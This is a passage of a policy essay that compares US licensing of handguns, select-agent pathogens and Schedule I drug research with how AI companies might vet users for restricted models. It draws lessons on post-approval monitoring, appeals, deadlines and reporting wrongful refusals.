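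Scientists expected the rules to damage research. *Pathogen Security* reports that the microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman worried that restricting access could delay work on vaccines and treatments and so leave society more exposed. Beatrice Dias and colleagues tested whether research had suffered in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (2010). They counted papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the laws, and compared them with papers on *Klebsiella*, a common bacterium that the rules don't cover.

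The number of papers and authors rose, largely because the government was spending far more on biodefence. But each paper cost two to five times as much research money as before, and more authors left the field than in *Klebsiella* research.

Not all of the extra cost came from the rules. When funding grows very fast, some of it goes into buildings and new staff who publish nothing for years, and testing a vaccine on animals costs more than basic research. The study can't separate these causes. It found that research had not become concentrated in a few gatekeeper institutions, contrary to critics' expectations. This finding also bears on the worry that AI vetting will entrench large laboratories.

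Nobody can say how many attacks the programme has prevented, for the same reason that nobody can say how many AI vetting has prevented. But the programme has not prevented careless handling of pathogens. In 2015 the Pentagon discovered that an army laboratory in Utah had sent live anthrax to almost 200 other laboratories over about a decade, believing it had killed the samples.

### The anthrax letters

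In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted envelopes of anthrax spores to journalists and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, a former army scientist, and the government later paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million. The FBI then turned to Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the army's main biodefence laboratory and had helped investigators examine the spores. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors charged him. The FBI closed the case in 2010, concluding that Ivins had acted alone.

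Its evidence was circumstantial. Genetic tests linked the spores to a flask that Ivins looked after, and he had worked unusually late in the laboratory on the nights before the letters went out. But other people had access to the flask. In 2011 a National Academy of Sciences committee found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it, and that science alone could not settle where the spores came from. Some of Ivins's colleagues never believed he did it.

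Even if the FBI named the wrong man, the culprit was most likely an insider. The spores belonged to the Ames strain, which is rare in nature but was widely used in research laboratories, so whoever sent them had probably worked in a laboratory or got them from someone who did.

The FBI's security check didn't exist in 2001, and it probably wouldn't have stopped Ivins, who had no criminal record. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later concluded that his medical history should have disqualified him from holding a security clearance, but that nobody had looked at it properly. Since 2012, laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents have had to assess whether staff are suitable before giving them access and keep assessing them afterwards. These assessments should catch some people, but they also give a scientist who feels depressed a reason not to see a doctor.

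### Research on controlled drugs

American law puts controlled drugs into five schedules. Schedule I is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use, such as heroin, LSD and psilocybin. A scientist who wants to study one needs a registration for that drug from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The health department judges her qualifications and the merit of her research plan, and DEA agents may inspect the safe where she will keep the drug. She may need a state licence too.

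When Nora Volkow ran the National Institute on Drug Abuse, she told Congress that researchers reported waiting more than a year for registration to study Schedule I drugs. The scheduling rules make this worse, because a drug stays in Schedule I until someone shows that it has a medical use, and registration slows the researchers who might show this.

On paper, the DEA's appeal process is better than any AI company's. An applicant can get a hearing before an administrative judge, whose recommendation the head of the DEA can reject, and then go to a federal court. Lyle Craker, a plant scientist in Massachusetts, applied in 2001 to grow cannabis for research because the only legal supplier was a university in Mississippi. The administrative judge sided with him in 2007, but the DEA refused him in 2009 and didn't start approving other growers until 2021.

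Congress made the process faster in July 2025 with the HALT Fentanyl Act. A scientist who is already registered to research Schedule I or II drugs can notify the DEA of a new project and begin 30 days later. Otherwise, the DEA has 45 days to approve her or start formal proceedings to refuse her. This faster route is only for research that certain federal departments conduct or fund, or that the Food and Drug Administration already oversees as a trial of a new drug. A privately funded scientist without such a trial still has to use the old process. In December 2025, President Trump told officials to speed up moving cannabis to Schedule III, where the research rules are looser.

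The controls on medical opioids have done badly both at preventing misuse and at getting the drugs to patients who need them. Between 2002 and 2013, as overdose deaths rose, the DEA let manufacturers roughly quadruple their production of the painkiller oxycodone, according to the Justice Department's inspector general. Licensed companies made the pills and licensed doctors prescribed them. Meanwhile, much of the world had almost no morphine. In 2017 a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* calculated that low-income countries got 0.1 of the 298.5 tonnes of medical opioids distributed each year, about 0.03%.

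The commission counted 61 million people a year with serious suffering that palliative care could relieve. A 2025 update put the figure for 2021 at 73.5 million, about 80% of them in low- and middle-income countries. The World Health Organization found that typical morphine use in 2021 was about 63 times higher in rich countries than in the poorest.

Price explains little of the shortage, since generic morphine is cheap. The commission estimated that $145 million a year would cover it if every country paid the lowest available prices. A 1961 treaty requires governments to estimate how much their patients will need and to license every import, and some health ministries lack the staff to do this well. Many doctors have no training in using opioids, and officials fear addiction. These obstacles can leave cancer patients in Haiti without morphine even though nobody has judged them untrustworthy.

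### Which lessons apply to AI

| | Handguns | Select agents | Schedule I research | Restricted AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the licence covers | A physical object that lasts for decades | Living material that a scientist can grow more of | A physical substance that people use up | A service that runs on the developer's computers |
| Number of users | Tens of millions of owners | Thousands of people in a few hundred laboratories | Probably hundreds of researchers | Thousands with approval, among hundreds of millions of ordinary users |
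| Monitoring after approval | Almost none | Inspections and inventories, which can miss a tiny sample | Stock records and inspections | The developer can log every request |
| Licensor | Police or sheriff | Federal departments, with FBI checks | DEA, advised by the health department | Usually the company that sells the model |
| Substitutes | Stolen guns, illegal sellers | Natural samples, synthetic DNA | Illegal drugs | Open-weight models, older closed models |

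AI's biggest advantage over these other cases is that the provider can monitor use after approval. A sheriff has to guess what a buyer will do with a gun over the next thirty years and will see none of it. OpenAI can approve Tomas, the freelance security researcher, on weaker evidence, watch what he asks for, and stop answering as soon as something goes wrong. The reliable test that LaFollette wanted can therefore continue after approval, so the first decision doesn't have to be as good, except when Tomas is asking for something he could keep, such as an exploit.

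The anthrax case is a reason to use that advantage on everyone. An employee who passed every check in January may be in debt or furious with her employer by June. Mara, the bank's analyst, should therefore face the same monitoring as Tomas, and her approval should expire unless somebody renews it. Companies shouldn't relax their monitoring for large, respectable customers, because the FBI blamed the letters on someone who worked at that kind of institution.

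The biggest difference that counts against AI vetting is that substitutes are easier to get. In a state with a permit law, someone the police have refused still has to find an illegal seller, pay him and risk arrest, whereas someone OpenAI has refused can download GLM-5.3 at home. The Connecticut and Missouri estimates are therefore weak evidence of how much harm AI vetting prevents, and a 28% fall in gun homicides is not evidence that vetting would reduce hacking by 28% or any other amount.

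The finding about permits and background checks may carry over to AI. A check that people can avoid by going to another seller seems to achieve little, which supports OpenAI's decision to control resellers. The pathogen rules have a similar gap. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* points out that they cover synthetic genetic material only when it amounts to a whole genome, so shorter dangerous sequences fall outside them. Rules written for physical samples work poorly once people can send the important part as a file.

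The case for "shall issue" rules also applies well to hacking tools, although *Bruen* doesn't, because there is no constitutional right to use GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI could publish a list of requirements and promise access to everyone who meets them. The gun studies suggest that it should worry about how strict the list is, and it can set strict requirements without using discretion over individual applicants. A rule requiring ten credited vulnerabilities, two references and a monitored machine would keep out most applicants, but Tomas would know exactly what he had to do to qualify.

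Deciding who may use AI for pathogen design takes more judgment than checking a list, because a list can't anticipate every project. The DEA's division of labour is worth copying here. The health department judges the science and the DEA checks the security, so the people who fear misuse don't also decide whether the research has merit. An AI company could send a virologist's project to outside biologists and keep only the security check for itself. Craker's case shows why the original decider shouldn't be able to ignore an appeal.

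A company could immediately adopt a more modest idea from the 2025 law. An approved researcher who wants help with a new subject would send a notice and could start after 30 days unless the company objected. A new applicant would get an answer within 45 days. Both periods should be much shorter for hacking tools, since 45 days could be a third of the defenders' lead. The company should leave out the law's preference for federally backed research, because that preference would again judge people by their affiliation.

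Dias and colleagues' method would also be easy to apply to AI. A developer could count how many papers approved and refused users write, or how many flaws they repair, for the same money before and after it changes its rules. AI companies have better data on their users than the Dias team had on anthrax researchers, but none seems to have published a similar study.

The shortage of morphine suggests that licensors can have an incentive to refuse too often. A drug official who approves an import that is then stolen faces a scandal, but nobody blames him if he refuses it and patients suffer at home. An AI reviewer is in much the same position, since approving an attacker may make the news and refusing a virologist won't. But the oxycodone quotas show that a licensor can also be too generous, particularly when an industry wants to sell more. An AI company should report the legitimate requests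 it turned down as well as the misuse it stopped, so that the public learns about both kinds of mistake.

None of the three systems is a good model for ending a restriction. American law has kept psilocybin in Schedule I since 1970. Officials must review the list of select agents every two years, which is a sensible interval for microbes that change slowly. An AI company that waited two years to review its list of restricted capabilities would still be vetting people for access to capabilities that open-weight models had matched after six months.
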